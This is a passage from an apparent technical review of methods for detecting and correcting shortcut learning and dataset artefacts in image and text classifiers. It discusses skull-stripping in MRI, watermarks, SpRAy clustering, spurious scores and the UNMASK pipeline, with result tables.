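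Kauffmann and colleagues attribute these habits more to the training methods than to the data. CLIP learns to match pictures with captions, which text and faces help it do. SimCLR and BarlowTwins learn to recognise two crops of the same picture, and a person in the middle is likely to appear in both. An auditor who finds the same odd cluster in unrelated tasks should check whether the models share a base model, because cleaning each task's data would not change the representation they share.

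### Preprocessing that creates a cue

Some artefacts, like the padding around the aeroplanes, are not in the original files. Skull-stripping, a standard step in brain imaging, uses software to remove everything outside the brain from an MRI scan. Tinauer, Sackl and colleagues (2025), in *Skull-stripping induces shortcut learning in MRI-based Alzheimer’s disease classification*, tested whether this step introduces a cue that a classifier can use.

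They used 990 scans from 159 patients with Alzheimer's disease and 990 from 201 healthy controls, matched for age and sex. The scans came from ADNI, a widely used research database. The researchers prepared them with and without the skull. They also made black-and-white versions, in which every point brighter than a threshold became white and the rest black. This removes the contrast between grey and white matter and leaves mostly shape. They trained the same network design on each version up to 30 times, with different data splits and starting weights, and obtained these average accuracies:

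| Version of the scan | Skull kept | Skull removed |
|---|---|---|
| Original grey values | 71.1% | 81.6% |
| Black and white, low threshold | 62.5% | 78.1% |
| Black and white, middle threshold | 72.7% | 79.6% |
| Black and white, high threshold | 78.0% | 81.6% |

Accuracy varied by about four or five points between runs, so the small differences mean little. But removing the skull raised accuracy by ten points, and a black-and-white shape then worked as well as the full scan, so the networks evidently needed little of the tissue's texture. Heatmaps for the stripped scans highlighted the brain's contour and stayed fairly similar when the grey values were removed (correlations of 0.51 to 0.58). The correlation with heatmaps for the unstripped scans was only 0.13.

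The researchers conclude that stripping introduced the contour as a shortcut. But the table shows that the high-threshold version reached 78.0% with the skull still in place, so much of the gain was available without stripping. The networks probably also used the real shape of the brain.

Resizing can leave a cue that is hard to see in a pixel heatmap. Kauffmann and colleagues examined a simple detector of manufacturing defects, which compares each product photo with photos of flawless products. Its heatmaps mostly marked the defects, with some relevance scattered over the background. To explain the scatter, they split the relevance by spatial frequency and found that it came mostly from very fine detail.

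The photographs had been resized with a fast method that leaves such detail in. When the researchers switched to a better method that smooths it out, the detector's F1 score fell from 0.92 to 0.80 and the share of defects it missed rose from 4% to 26%, even though the pictures had improved. The relevant metadata would have been the resizing software's settings.

### Why experts disagree about the brain's outline

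Alzheimer's disease shrinks the brain, and doctors already use brain volume in diagnosis, so a model that detects shrinkage from the brain's outline is using legitimate evidence. But a skull-stripping program might also cut patients' brains differently from healthy ones, for example by leaving more tissue at the edge. The outline would then partly reflect the program. Either effect would produce relevance along the outline, so the heatmap can't be used to tell them apart.

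*A multi-modal graph-based framework for Alzheimer’s disease detection* reports a similar gain but interprets it the opposite way. Skull stripping raised the accuracy of its MRI classifier from 78.2% to 82.0%, which the paper attributes to removing noise and irrelevant features. Wargnier Dauchelle, Grenier and Sdika (2024) give a reason for more caution in *An unexpected confounder*. They found that networks used brain shape to classify scans from different databases even when they should not have.

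The accuracies and heatmaps are consistent with real shrinkage, a trace of the program, or both. Testing on scans from another hospital might not show which, because the trace could also appear in the new scans if they went through the same program. Stripping the same scans with a second program, or comparing the first program's outlines with hand-drawn ones, would be more informative.

Some of the disagreement would remain even then, because it is about what the model is for. Overall shrinkage may be enough to confirm advanced dementia. But a clinician trying to tell Alzheimer's from other diseases that shrink the brain would want the model to use more specific changes, and would count reliance on the outline as a fault.

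Stripping can also remove an artefact. The team that worked on left–right orientation stripped its scans so that the network could not use the capsule. The team also trained the network on copies of the scans mirrored before stripping, in case the stripping software itself left traces of left and right.

### Objects that accompany the class

An artefact that is a second object in the image is easy to identify once the heatmap highlights it, but harder to isolate. Anders and colleagues studied two known cases using networks pretrained on ImageNet. One was in ISIC 2019, a collection of skin photographs in which colourful plasters appear only in the largest class, a benign kind of mole. A network that uses plasters as evidence of a benign mole could miss a cancer next to a plaster.

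Their network classified 82% of the test images correctly. To measure how sensitive it was to plasters, they computed a concept activation vector from pictures of moles with and without plasters, then shifted the network's activations for all images along that vector. When they did this at a late layer, the average probability of the benign class rose from 0.51 to 0.94, and the average probability of the correct class fell from 0.97 to 0.11.

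These effects are large, but such a shift may be stronger than the effect of a real plaster. The vector also has to represent plasters, and its heatmaps picked them out precisely only in the late layer. In a middle layer, the heatmaps partly highlighted the mole. Pasting plasters onto pictures of cancers would be a more direct test. Records of which clinic took each picture could show whether one clinic routinely used the plasters.

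The other case was a network that classified gender with 94% accuracy on Adience, a collection of face photographs. Shirt collars are common in the pictures labelled "male" and rare in those labelled "female". The network's average probability of "male" was initially 0.51. It rose to 0.94 when the researchers shifted activations towards "collar" and fell to 0.40 when they suppressed the collar direction.

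One possible reason is that the direction included more than collars. Its heatmaps also gave some relevance to uncovered ears, which often appear in the same pictures. An auditor who named this cluster "collars" would have described only part of it. Suppression also worked poorly on women with collars, probably because the researchers had computed the direction from pictures of men only. In one case, suppression increased the collar's relevance.

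Collars also differ from plasters in that men wear them more often outside the dataset too, so better sampling would weaken the correlation but might not remove it. Whether the collar counts as an artefact therefore depends partly on the definition. The practical check is to label a sample of pictures for collars and compare the model's error rates on women with and without them.

### Selection of subjects

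If patients and controls differ in age or sex, a model can do fairly well by recognising age or sex. The heatmap then highlights ordinary anatomy, so a reader has no reason to suspect a problem. *ICON decomposition* (Rane, Simnacher and colleagues, 2026) therefore starts from the metadata. The method splits the variance of a layer's activations across all audited subjects into a share for each recorded property, a share for the outcome, and a share that none of these explains. If two properties overlap, the method assigns the variance they have in common to the stronger one.

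They used it on a network trained to recognise binge drinkers from brain scans of middle-aged and older people in UK Biobank, a large British health study. The network was right 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Out of 30 recorded properties, the analysis identified sex as a shortcut. A more common method, which tests whether each property can be predicted from the activations, gave ambiguous results because many of the properties are correlated. In a second network, which estimates age from brain scans, the analysis found no substantial shortcut.

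A modest imbalance is enough to produce such a result. If 60% of the drinkers and 40% of the controls were men, a model that relied only on sex would also be right 60% of the time. An auditor can calculate this figure from the metadata before training a model.

Assigning overlapping variance to the strongest property keeps the list of suspected shortcuts short, but it could hide a weaker shortcut that is closely correlated with sex. A large unexplained share may mean the list is incomplete, though that share may also include genuine signs of the condition that the outcome label does not capture.

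Repeated subjects cause a related problem. The Alzheimer's dataset has about six scans per patient, so a tight cluster of heatmaps may come from one person. As with near-duplicates, all of a person's scans should stay in the same split, and Tinauer and colleagues did this. The subject number is enough to check whether a cluster is one person and whether anyone's scans fall in more than one split.

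### Annotators' habits

Annotators leave cues in the text they write, such as "never" in contradictions, and in the labels they choose. Cues in the labels are hard to spot because the annotators were looking at the right object, so the heatmap highlights it too. For example, Tinauer and colleagues cite a specificity of only 44% to 71% for diagnosing Alzheimer's disease in living patients, because other conditions have similar symptoms. A model trained on such diagnoses may also learn the doctors' mistakes.

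Sometimes the annotator's opinion is visible in the picture. Some skin photographs contain surgical markings, which Rane and colleagues list among the known shortcuts. If a doctor drew the marking because the spot already looked suspicious, a model that uses the marking is relying on the doctor's judgement, which it can't do when a patient photographs an unmarked spot at home.

To separate a habit from a valid rule, an auditor can measure the link between cue and label for each annotator separately. If the link is strong for two annotators and absent for the other ten, it probably reflects a habit, provided they all received similar cases. If all twelve show it, they may share the habit or the rule may be right. The auditor then needs labels that do not depend on the annotators' judgement, such as biopsy results for the skin photographs.

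## Missed artefacts and false alarms in controlled tests

Nobody knows how many artefacts a real dataset contains, so an audit of one can't show how many it missed. To measure misses, researchers plant an artefact. They add a mark to the training images of one class, train a model, confirm by experiment that the model relies on the mark, and check whether the explanations point to it. To measure false alarms, they train a second model on data in which the mark doesn't help predict the class, and check whether its explanations point to the mark anyway.

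### The spurious score

In *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) used three tasks: estimating age group from hand X-rays, grading arthritis from knee X-rays, and recognising ten dog breeds. They added a hospital's text tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background to the images of one class at a time.

To confirm reliance without using any explanation, they defined a spurious score. Let j be the class with the artefact, f(x) the class that the model predicts for a clean image x, and x⁺ the same image with the artefact added. The score is

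P( f(x⁺) = j | f(x) ≠ j )

For example, suppose a model assigns 200 clean X-rays to other age groups. If adding the tag changes 180 of those predictions to "pre-puberty", the score is 0.90. The researchers called a model spurious if it scored above 0.85, and normal if it scored below 0.1 for every class and all three artefacts.

These thresholds exclude models in between, probably including the network that used border padding as a secondary cue for aeroplanes. The results therefore apply to models that depend almost entirely on an artefact, which should be the easiest to detect.

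### Heatmaps for the tag and the blur

The researchers compared heatmaps with a structural similarity index, which is 1 for identical pictures and close to 0 for unrelated ones. As a rule of thumb, they treated 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate, and above 0.75 as high. They tested plain gradients, SmoothGrad (which averages gradients over noisy copies of the image), Integrated Gradients and Guided Backpropagation (which passes only positive signals back through the network).

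Their known-signal measure compares the spurious model's heatmap for a marked image with an ideal heatmap that highlights only the artefact. The unknown-signal measure, which they call the cause-for-concern measure, compares the spurious and normal models on images without the artefact. A high value means that the spurious model looks normal. The false-alarm measure compares the two models on marked images, and a variant compares the normal model's heatmap with the ideal one. These are the values for the hand X-rays:

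| Comparison | Tag, gradient | Tag, Guided Backpropagation | Blur, gradient | Blur, Guided Backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spurious model and ideal heatmap, marked images | 0.65 | 0.81 | 0.21 | 0.13 |
| Spurious and normal models, clean images | 0.37 | 0.75 | 0.28 | 0.64 |
| Spurious and normal models, marked images | 0.51 | 0.68 | 0.48 | 0.51 |
| Normal model and ideal heatmap, marked images | 0.56 | 0.61 | – | – |

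The heatmaps showed the tag fairly well but barely showed the blur. The known-signal measure for blur was between 0.13 and 0.35 across all three tasks and four methods.

The last row is more worrying, because the normal model did not use the tag but its heatmaps still resembled the ideal heatmap for a model that does. On the dog photographs, the plain gradient matched that ideal slightly better for the normal model (0.76) than for the spurious one (0.71), so someone looking at those heatmaps could not have told which model relied on the tag.

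Guided Backpropagation had the highest known-signal values for the tag, but its heatmaps for the two models were also the most alike. Adebayo and colleagues cite earlier findings that such methods barely respond to the parameters in a network's upper layers. Their heatmaps mostly show the structure of the image, so they will highlight a tag for almost any model.

I find the unknown-signal result less conclusive than the researchers do. They conclude that heatmaps of clean images don't reveal the problem, but a value of 0.37 is weak similarity on their own scale, so the two models' heatmaps did differ. Interpreting that number would require the same figure for two normal models trained from different starting weights. A difference is also of little use to an auditor who has only one model and doesn't know what its heatmaps should look like.

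### Concepts and influential examples

For concept activation vectors, the researchers had a radiologist label six regions of the hand as legitimate concepts and added the artefacts as further concepts. When the researchers tested for each artefact by name, the test detected reliance on the tag and the stripe but not on the blur. The scores for the legitimate concepts did not differ significantly between spurious and normal models, so an auditor who tested only those concepts would have noticed nothing. The concept test gave fewer false alarms than the heatmaps.

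Automatic concept discovery could in principle remove the need to name the artefact. One such method cuts images into segments and treats groups of similar segments as concepts. When Adebayo and colleagues tried its segmentation step, it isolated the tag in only 25% of the examples and was ineffective for the stripe and the blur.

Ranking training examples by influence function worked for all three artefacts, including blur, if the auditor started from a marked image, because the top examples then tended to have the same mark. But a common quality check for such rankings, the share of top examples from the test image's own class, also improved for the spurious model. This makes sense because the mark occurs in only one class, but an auditor using this check would have become more confident in the worse model.

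### What 200 people concluded

The researchers also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for deployment. They told only some participants about possible artefacts. The table gives the median answers on a scale from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely").

| Explanation shown | Normal model, uninformed | Normal model, informed | Spurious model, uninformed | Spurious model, informed |
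|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad heatmaps | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential examples | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Predictions only | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Only the informed participants who were given concept scores rejected the spurious model. A concept score is a number for a named artefact, so a reader who already suspects the tag can check its score directly, whereas a heatmap has to be interpreted.

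The explanations were of some use to uninformed participants, whose median rating of the spurious model fell from 4 to 3 with each type. But with influential examples, the median for the normal model fell by the same amount, so participants had become more cautious in general. With heatmaps and concept scores, they rated the normal model higher than the spurious one, but a median rating of 3 would not stop people from deploying a model controlled by an artefact.

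### Scanning a dataset is a different situation

The unknown-signal measure assumes that the auditor sees only clean images. This fits the paper's opening example, in which an engineer has to judge a finished model without knowing about the tags in its training data. The assumption fails for an auditor who computes heatmaps for the whole training set, because that set includes the marked images.

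The relevant measures for a dataset scan are the known-signal and false-alarm measures. The heatmaps would show the tag, but they would also show tags that the model ignores. Scanning more heatmaps would not help with the blur, because they show it poorly even in blurred images. The unknown-signal measure matters again if the training data are unavailable or the artefact is so rare that a sample misses it.

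People may also fail to recognise the problem even when the collection includes the marked heatmaps. Clustering can group similar heatmaps, but someone still has to notice that a tag is out of place. Adebayo and colleagues did not test clustered explanations on their participants, so their study doesn't show how much grouping would have helped.

### A classifier in place of the human reader

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) replied to the paper in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* by separating what explanations contain from what people notice in them. Instead of human readers, they used a classifier that receives one explanation and predicts whether it came from a spurious or a normal model. The divergence score is the classifier's accuracy on models it has not seen, where 0.5 is the accuracy expected from guessing.

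The idea comes from information theory. With equal numbers of both kinds of explanation, the lowest possible loss of such a classifier, in bits, is

ℓ = 1 − D

where D is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two sets of explanations. D is 0 if the sets are indistinguishable and 1 if they never overlap. In practice the trained classifiers fell short of this limit, so the researchers report accuracy instead.

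The artefacts were a small square, a stripe, and noise over the whole image. For each one, they trained 100 spurious and 100 normal models on simple computer-generated shapes, then used 70 of each to train the classifier and 30 of each to test it. The table gives the range of accuracies over the three artefacts.

| Explanation | Flat shapes, all images | Flat shapes, clean images of other classes | 3D shapes, all images | 3D shapes, clean images of other classes |
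|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 72–83% | 59–69% | 99–100% | 98–100% |
| Influential examples (TracIn) | 80–89% | 71–86% | 68–87% | 62–84% |
| Extracted concepts | 71–74% | 58–65% | 57–72% | 56–64% |

Even explanations of clean images from unaffected classes contained information about the artefact. For the 3D shapes, the classifier identified spurious models almost perfectly from these heatmaps, although Cardozo and colleagues saw nothing in them that would alert a person.

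This result shows that the failure in the user study was not necessarily caused by a lack of information in the explanations. It does not give auditors a way to detect unknown artefacts, because the classifier learned from 140 labelled models with the same artefact, which had to be known in advance. The classifier may also have recognised a side effect of the artefact. A model that can rely on a square may learn less about shapes, which could change its heatmaps everywhere without showing what it learned instead.

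Cardozo and colleagues also tested the earlier measures on artificial explanations. On the known-signal measure, a perfect heatmap scored 1.000 and random noise scored 0.965, while their own score fell from 82% for the perfect heatmap to 51% for the noise. The known-signal measure did distinguish tags from blur on the X-rays and dogs, but its values need a random baseline to be judged high or low.

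### Watermarks that carry no information

In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) studied false alarms more directly. They made three versions of a collection of 4,800 cat and 4,800 dog photographs. In the class-linked version, 80% of the dog pictures and 20% of the cat pictures had a translucent watermark over part of the image. In the balanced version, half the pictures in each class had the watermark, and in the third version none did. They trained 25 small convolutional networks on each version, using five random splits and five sets of starting weights.

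The networks' AUC on each kind of test set confirms that the class-linked watermark misled them:

| Training data | Test: class-linked | Test: balanced | Test: no watermark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class-linked | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.86 |
| Balanced | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| No watermark | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.90 |

The researchers then added the watermark to every test picture and computed heatmaps with five methods. They divided the average absolute attribution per watermark pixel by the average over the whole picture, so a value of 2 means that watermark pixels received twice the usual attribution. An edge-detection filter, which involves no model at all, served as a comparison. These are the averages over cats and dogs:

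| Method | Class-linked | Balanced | No watermark in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 1.8 | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Gradient SHAP | 1.8 | 1.7 | 2.3 |
| LRP, ε-rule | 1.9 | 1.7 | 2.2 |
| LRP, αβ-rule | 2.0 | 1.7 | 3.0 |
| Deconvolution | 1.4 | 1.3 | 1.8 |
| Edge filter | 1.7 | 1.7 | 1.7 |

In pictures without the watermark, the same area scored about 1.0 to 1.2. Whether a picture had the watermark explained 45% to 67% of the variation in these scores, depending on the method. Whether the watermark had been class-linked or balanced in training explained 2% to 3%. Clark and colleagues conclude that the heatmaps mainly respond to salient structure in the picture and only slightly to what the model learned.

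The 3% somewhat understates the effect of training, because half of the scores come from pictures without a watermark. For LRP with the ε-rule, the watermark's presence explained 70% of the variation in the class-linked and balanced settings together, so training explained roughly a tenth of the remaining 30%. That effect is still far too small for an auditor to tell from one heatmap whether a watermark was class-linked.

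The networks in the last column had never seen a watermark, yet they gave it the most attribution. It also affected their output. Their AUC fell from 0.90 to 0.87 when half of each class had the watermark, and to 0.85 when it was mostly on dogs, which suggests that they took it as weak evidence for "cat". So those heatmaps may correctly show what influenced the output, even though the training data contained no watermark. This cannot happen when an auditor explains the training images themselves, so the comparison that matters for a dataset audit is between the first two columns.

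Even in the balanced setting, the attribution may not be simply a mistake. If a translucent watermark covers a cat's ear, the network may need to recognise the watermark in order to discount it. Statisticians call such a feature a suppressor: it carries no information about the class by itself but helps remove interference from a feature that does. A heatmap that highlights the watermark then describes the computation correctly, but an auditor would be wrong to interpret it as Clever Hans behaviour.

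### How far the study's choices matter

The researchers repeated the experiment with the colour scale inverted, so that dark pixels had high values and bright ones had low values. The images contained the same information, and the networks did equally well. But with LRP's ε-rule and Gradient SHAP, the bright watermark now received less attribution than the same area without it. Deconvolution and LRP's αβ-rule still highlighted it.

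This matches the problem that zero-valued pixels cause for LRP, as with the black backgrounds in video games. Clark and colleagues deliberately kept the software's default settings and did not test the mixture of rules that Anders and colleagues use. A better pixel rule might therefore remove part of the bias towards bright areas, but it is less likely to remove the bias towards edges.

A second experiment tested lightness, an artefact that isn't confined to one part of a picture. In 30,000 photographs of animals and vehicles, the researchers darkened half of the animal pictures and lightened half of the vehicle pictures. The networks' AUC fell from 0.97 to 0.64 when lightness no longer indicated the class. For four of the five methods, the share of attribution on the lightness channel increased with the picture's brightness, regardless of how the network had been trained. For deconvolution,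 the share was higher for both dark and light pictures, but only when lightness had been linked to the class in training.

I would most like to see the study's use of absolute values changed. Suppose two areas of a class-linked watermark have scores of +5 and +1, and the same areas of a balanced one have +3 and −3. The absolute values add up to 6 in both cases, but the signed scores add up to 6 and 0. A class-linked watermark should be consistent evidence for one class, so the signs that the study's measure discards may distinguish it from a balanced one.

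The networks were also small, with three convolutional layers, and the watermark's lettering and logo covered about 12% of the picture. No reply seems to have been published by early December 2026, so it is still unclear how signed scores, larger pretrained networks or smaller marks would change the results.

### What this implies for clustering

Clark and colleagues computed the main pattern of variation across the heatmaps of 1,440 watermarked test pictures. The watermark was clearly visible in that pattern for every method, including in the balanced setting and in networks trained without watermarked pictures. A harmless watermark could therefore easily produce its own cluster and a high separability score, although they did not cluster the heatmaps.

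This does not always happen. The source tag on the horse pictures produced no cluster for the network that ignored it. That tag was small and sat in a corner, while the cat and dog watermark was large and overlapped the animals. SpRAy's downsizing may also make the positive and negative scores in a harmless watermark partly cancel out. Running SpRAy on the three kinds of network would settle the question with little extra work.

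Until someone does that, a cluster with a watermark is a reason to count watermarks in every class. In the balanced collection, the counts would be equal for cats and dogs, and the auditor could drop the candidate without further testing. Counting cannot rule out a watermark as a problem if it is linked to the class but the model ignores it.

### How well SpRAy recovers small groups

Delzer and Bender tested whether SpRAy can tell which images contain an artefact when exceptions are very rare. They built four collections, each with 1,000 images in two classes. In the symmetric version, a feature matched the class in 98% of the images, which left ten exceptions in each class. In the asymmetric version, one class had ten exceptions and the feature was evenly split in the other. The features were background brightness, the opacity of a watermark on face photographs, the colour cast of tissue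 slides from two hospitals, and gender in a task about hair colour.

The table shows how many of the images that SpRAy assigned to each rare group belonged there. Every such group had ten members.

| Feature | Symmetric version, first class | Symmetric version, second class | Asymmetric version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Background brightness | 10 of 10 | 9 of 11 | 9 of 9 |
| Watermark opacity | 6 of 30 | 7 of 12 | No usable clusters |
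| Hospital colour cast | No usable clusters | 8 of 11 | 9 of 11 |
| Gender | No usable clusters | No usable clusters | No usable clusters |

SpRAy performed poorly on the watermark despite its high overall accuracy. It labelled about 94% of the 500 images in the first class correctly, but labelling all of them as ordinary would have been 98% accurate.

SpRAy's original success was finding a watermark, so this failure is surprising. But every face photograph had a watermark, and only its opacity varied, on a continuous scale, so the clustering had no clear boundary to find. The groups were also tiny. With 500 images in a class, setting the neighbour count to log n would give about 6, so a group of ten is barely large enough to form a separate cluster.

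In some of the apparent failures, SpRAy may have found real artefacts other than the planted one. On the tissue slides, it grouped images by a black bar that appeared only in the healthy class, and on the face photographs it grouped them by background colour. Delzer and Bender suspect that both features had become correlated with the labels by chance when they drew their small samples. They had no true labels for these features, so a test that counts only the planted artefact scores such clusters as misses.

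A fifth collection, of microscope images of ovarian follicles, had a natural artefact. Mature follicles tend to be larger, but the valid criterion for maturity is the number of cell layers around them. SpRAy's labels were 63% to 97% correct, depending on the group. Many follicles were close to the size that separates "small" from "large", so the true labels were somewhat arbitrary.

### Correcting models with imperfect labels

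Most methods for correcting a model need to know which images contain the artefact. Delzer and Bender ran four such methods twice, once with true labels and once with SpRAy's:

- Deep feature reweighting (DFR) retrains the last layer on equal numbers of images from every combination of class and artefact.
- Group DRO retrains the whole network with more weight on the combinations where it does worst.
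- P-ClArC removes the artefact's concept direction from the network's activations.
- RR-ClArC retrains the network with a penalty for sensitivity to that direction.

The fifth method, counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD), doesn't need such labels. It edits images to change the model's prediction and asks a teacher whether the true class has changed too. If it hasn't, CFKD adds the edited image to the training data with its original label.

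The table gives the average accuracy, in per cent, over the four combinations of class and artefact. Where a cell has two figures, the first uses true labels and the second uses SpRAy's labels.

| Collection | Uncorrected | DFR | Group DRO | P-ClArC | RR-ClArC | CFKD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness, symmetric | 51.1 | 52.1 / 52.1 | 61.3 / 64.2 | 78.6 / 76.1 | 79.6 / 86.8 | 94.5 |
| Brightness, asymmetric | 68.1 | 73.9 / 68.8 | 77.1 / 76.8 | 85.2 / 76.2 | 92.4 / 90.4 | 91.5 |
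| Watermark, symmetric | 51.3 | 57.5 / 54.0 | 56.3 / 59.6 | 65.9 / 64.6 | 68.7 / 57.0 | 79.6 |
| Colour cast, asymmetric | 75.4 | 81.8 / 77.5 | 81.0 / 77.0 | 81.5 / 76.5 | 75.1 / 75.8 | 75.4 |
| Follicle size | 72.5 | 82.7 / 76.1 | 79.2 / 73.5 | 76.6 / 78.3 | 79.8 / 68.8 | 83.9 |

On average over these five rows, Group DRO scored about one percentage point lower with SpRAy's labels than with true labels, and the other three methods scored three to four points lower. However, the table omits the four collections for which SpRAy gave no adequate labels. An auditor without true labels could not have applied any of the four methods to those collections.

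Any single difference in the table means little. On the symmetric brightness images, SpRAy's labels were almost perfect, yet RR-ClArC did seven points better with them than with the true ones. This is probably due to how the researchers chose between versions of the corrected model. Each rare group had only two validation images, so one image could move the validation average by 12.5 points. For the watermark, one version of RR-ClArC trained with SpRAy's labels would have done about as well as the best version trained with true labels, but the researchers chose another because some validation images were mislabelled.

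CFKD did best in six of the nine collections when the other methods had true labels. It improved accuracy on the asymmetric hair-colour images from 76.2% to 87.2%, while no other method exceeded 78.6%. The comparison favours CFKD in one respect, because it learned from a stand-in for a human expert, a model trained on balanced data, which the other methods did not have. DFR was at a disadvantage because outside the follicle collection it had only 32 images to learn from, and the network had usually fitted them already. Bender is also one of CFKD's developers. CFKD achieved nothing on the asymmetric tissue slides, and the researchers could not identify why.

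### Results by type of artefact

The table below combines results from the four studies. A dash marks a combination that none of them tested. The row for simple shapes describes what a trained classifier could detect, which is more than a person would.

| Artefact | Single heatmaps | Clustered heatmaps | Concepts | Influential examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text tag or stripe | Detected, but also flagged in normal models | – | Detected when tested by name, few false alarms | Detected when starting from a marked image |
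| Blurred background | Missed | – | Missed even when tested by name | Detected when starting from a blurred image |
| Translucent watermark | Flagged whether or not it was linked to the class | – | – | – |
| Watermark of varying opacity | – | Partly detected in one version, missed in the other | – | – |
| Lightness of the whole picture | Mostly followed the picture's brightness, whatever the model had learned | – | – | – |
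| Background brightness | – | Detected | – | – |
| Hospital colour cast | – | Partly detected, once displaced by a black bar | – | – |
| Follicle size | – | Partly detected | – | – |
| Gender | – | Missed, with images grouped by background colour | – | – |
| Square, stripe or noise on simple shapes | 72–100% accuracy | – | 57–74% accuracy | 68–89% accuracy |

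## Confirming an artefact and correcting the data

It makes sense to start checking a candidate artefact by counting how often the feature occurs with the label, which takes almost no effort. Editing the inputs should come last, because edits are slow to make and easy to get wrong.

### Association and errors

Counting requires a rule for deciding whether each example contains the feature. The rule can be a line of code for text, while images may need a small detector or a person to label a sample. The auditor should compute the odds ratio on examples that were not used to write the rule.

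The next check uses examples where the feature is present but the true label differs from the one the feature predicts. If a model treats negation words as a sign of contradiction, it should wrongly answer "contradiction" more often when a pair of compatible sentences contains one. Suppose it does so for 60 of 300 compatible pairs with a negation word (20%) and 90 of 900 without one (10%). A two-proportion test gives a z of 4.5, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

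However, the pairs with negation words may simply be harder. Ravuru and Srivastava ran this check on ten patterns in the MNLI sentence pairs, and all ten passed with both BERT and RoBERTa. One then failed the intervention test with BERT, and four failed it with RoBERTa. Checking errors is therefore useful for dropping weak candidates, but only an intervention can confirm a candidate.

### The sensitivity formula

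Anders and colleagues define sensitivity with an artefact model h, which takes an input without the artefact and returns the same input with it. For a watermark, h can blend the mark into the picture, so that a pixel x becomes (1 − α)x + αz, where z is the watermark's pixel and α its opacity. If f is the classifier and X⁻ is a set of inputs without the artefact, the sensitivity is the average size of the change in output:

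S = (1/|X⁻|) Σ ‖f(h(x)) − f(x)‖

For a single probability, the double bars mean the absolute value. In this invented example with four pictures, the output is the probability of "truck". The last column shows a control edit, a plain patch as large and visible as the watermark.

| Picture | Unedited | With the watermark | With the plain patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.25 |
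| C | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.65 |
| D | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Average size of change (S) | | 0.25 | 0.075 |
| Average change with its sign | | +0.20 | 0 |

S measures any disturbance, so even the patch scores above zero. The signed average shows whether the edit pushes the model towards the class, which the watermark does and the patch does not. Unlike the spurious score, both measures also include shifts too small to change the predicted class.

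The formula also works for removal, using a model that takes the artefact out. Anders and colleagues point out that adding an artefact is usually easier, because removing an opaque watermark means inventing the pixels underneath. Adding the artefact shows whether it can push the model towards a class, while removing it shows whether the model's correct answers depend on it. It is best to do both, as Lapuschkin and colleagues did with the source tag.

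The average change in probability can hide a model's reliance on an artefact if the model is very confident. *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models* (Matton, Picard and colleagues, 2026) instead uses the average shift in log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)). A log-odds shift of 1 raises a probability of 0.50 to 0.73, but raises a probability of 0.95 only to 0.98.

Their analysis also implies how large the shift should be. Suppose the cue is independent of the rest of the text within each class, and the model has learned the probabilities in its training data exactly. Then adding the cue shifts the log-odds by the logarithm of the cue's odds ratio. With an odds ratio of 4, the shift is 1.39, enough to move a probability from 0.50 to 0.80. A much smaller shift means the model uses the cue less than the data would justify, perhaps because other words give it the same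 information.

### Controls

An edit can change more than the feature it targets. In one test, *Reactive Model Correction* (Bareeva, Dreyer and colleagues, 2024) adds a green box to computer-generated pictures of birds. In one picture the box hides much of the beak, so the network's response reflects both the hidden beak and the added box. A neutral patch in the same place would also hide the beak, so the difference between the network's responses to the two edits better estimates the box's effect. For text, the equivalent control is a rewrite that changes about as many words but keeps the cue.

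The edited input must also remain plausible. Delzer and Bender warn that networks behave unpredictably on inputs unlike their training data, and that a barely visible noise pattern can change a prediction without revealing anything about the concepts the model uses. An ungrammatical sentence or a stamp with unnaturally sharp edges could have a similar effect.

The direction of a text edit can also matter. Matton and colleagues note that changing a text to one value of a cue may take a single natural substitution, while changing it to another may take a longer and less fluent rewrite. They also doubt that a truly neutral version always exists. A biography without any gendered words may read oddly, so it is safer to compare a "she" version with a "he" version than to compare either with an ungendered one.

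The most informative control, which also takes the most resources, is a second model with the same design and training settings but no artefact in its training data. The auditor applies the same edits to both models. Some change is likely even in the second model, as happened in Clark and colleagues' networks trained without watermarks. Only the additional change in the audited model is evidence that it learned the artefact.

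### A worked case: UNMASK

In August 2026, Ravuru and Srivastava published UNMASK, a pipeline that automates the whole sequence for text. They divided 5,000 MNLI training pairs into batches of 40 and showed them to GPT-4o without labels. GPT-4o proposed up to five surface patterns per batch, giving 625 candidates. Each candidate has a description and a line of Python that returns true or false for any sentence pair. For example, the negation pattern is true if the second sentence contains any of 21 words, including "never", "no" and "don't". Because the definition is code, every later step tests exactly the same pattern.

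A second language model, Qwen3-32B, checked the code against the descriptions, and GPT-4o rewrote faulty lines. After software merged duplicates, 172 patterns remained. The researchers tested each pattern's association with each label on 70% of the examples, corrected for the number of tests, and repeated the test on the other 30%. They dropped any pattern present in more than 90% of a class, since it might be part of the task's definition, and kept the ten highest-scoring ones.

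The paper's introduction gives an odds ratio of 2.86 for the word "never", but its tables show that the figure is for the whole negation pattern.

For the intervention, GPT-4o edited sentence pairs as little as possible to remove a pattern while preserving the relation between the sentences. The pattern's code checked that the pattern was gone. Qwen3-32B then judged the relation without seeing the intended label, and rejected edits went back to GPT-4o with feedback. A pattern was confirmed if removing it lowered the probability of the associated label by more than 3 percentage points on average, with a p-value below 0.01.

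The researchers confirmed nine of the ten patterns for BERT and six for RoBERTa, and the results were the same in all three training runs of each model. The table shows five of the patterns.

| Pattern and associated label | Odds ratio | Edited pairs | Average fall for BERT | Confirmed for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than two shared words (entailment) | 3.49 | 106 | 15.0 points | Both |
| Second sentence over 1.5 times as long (neutral) | 3.26 | 93 | 11.1 points | Both |
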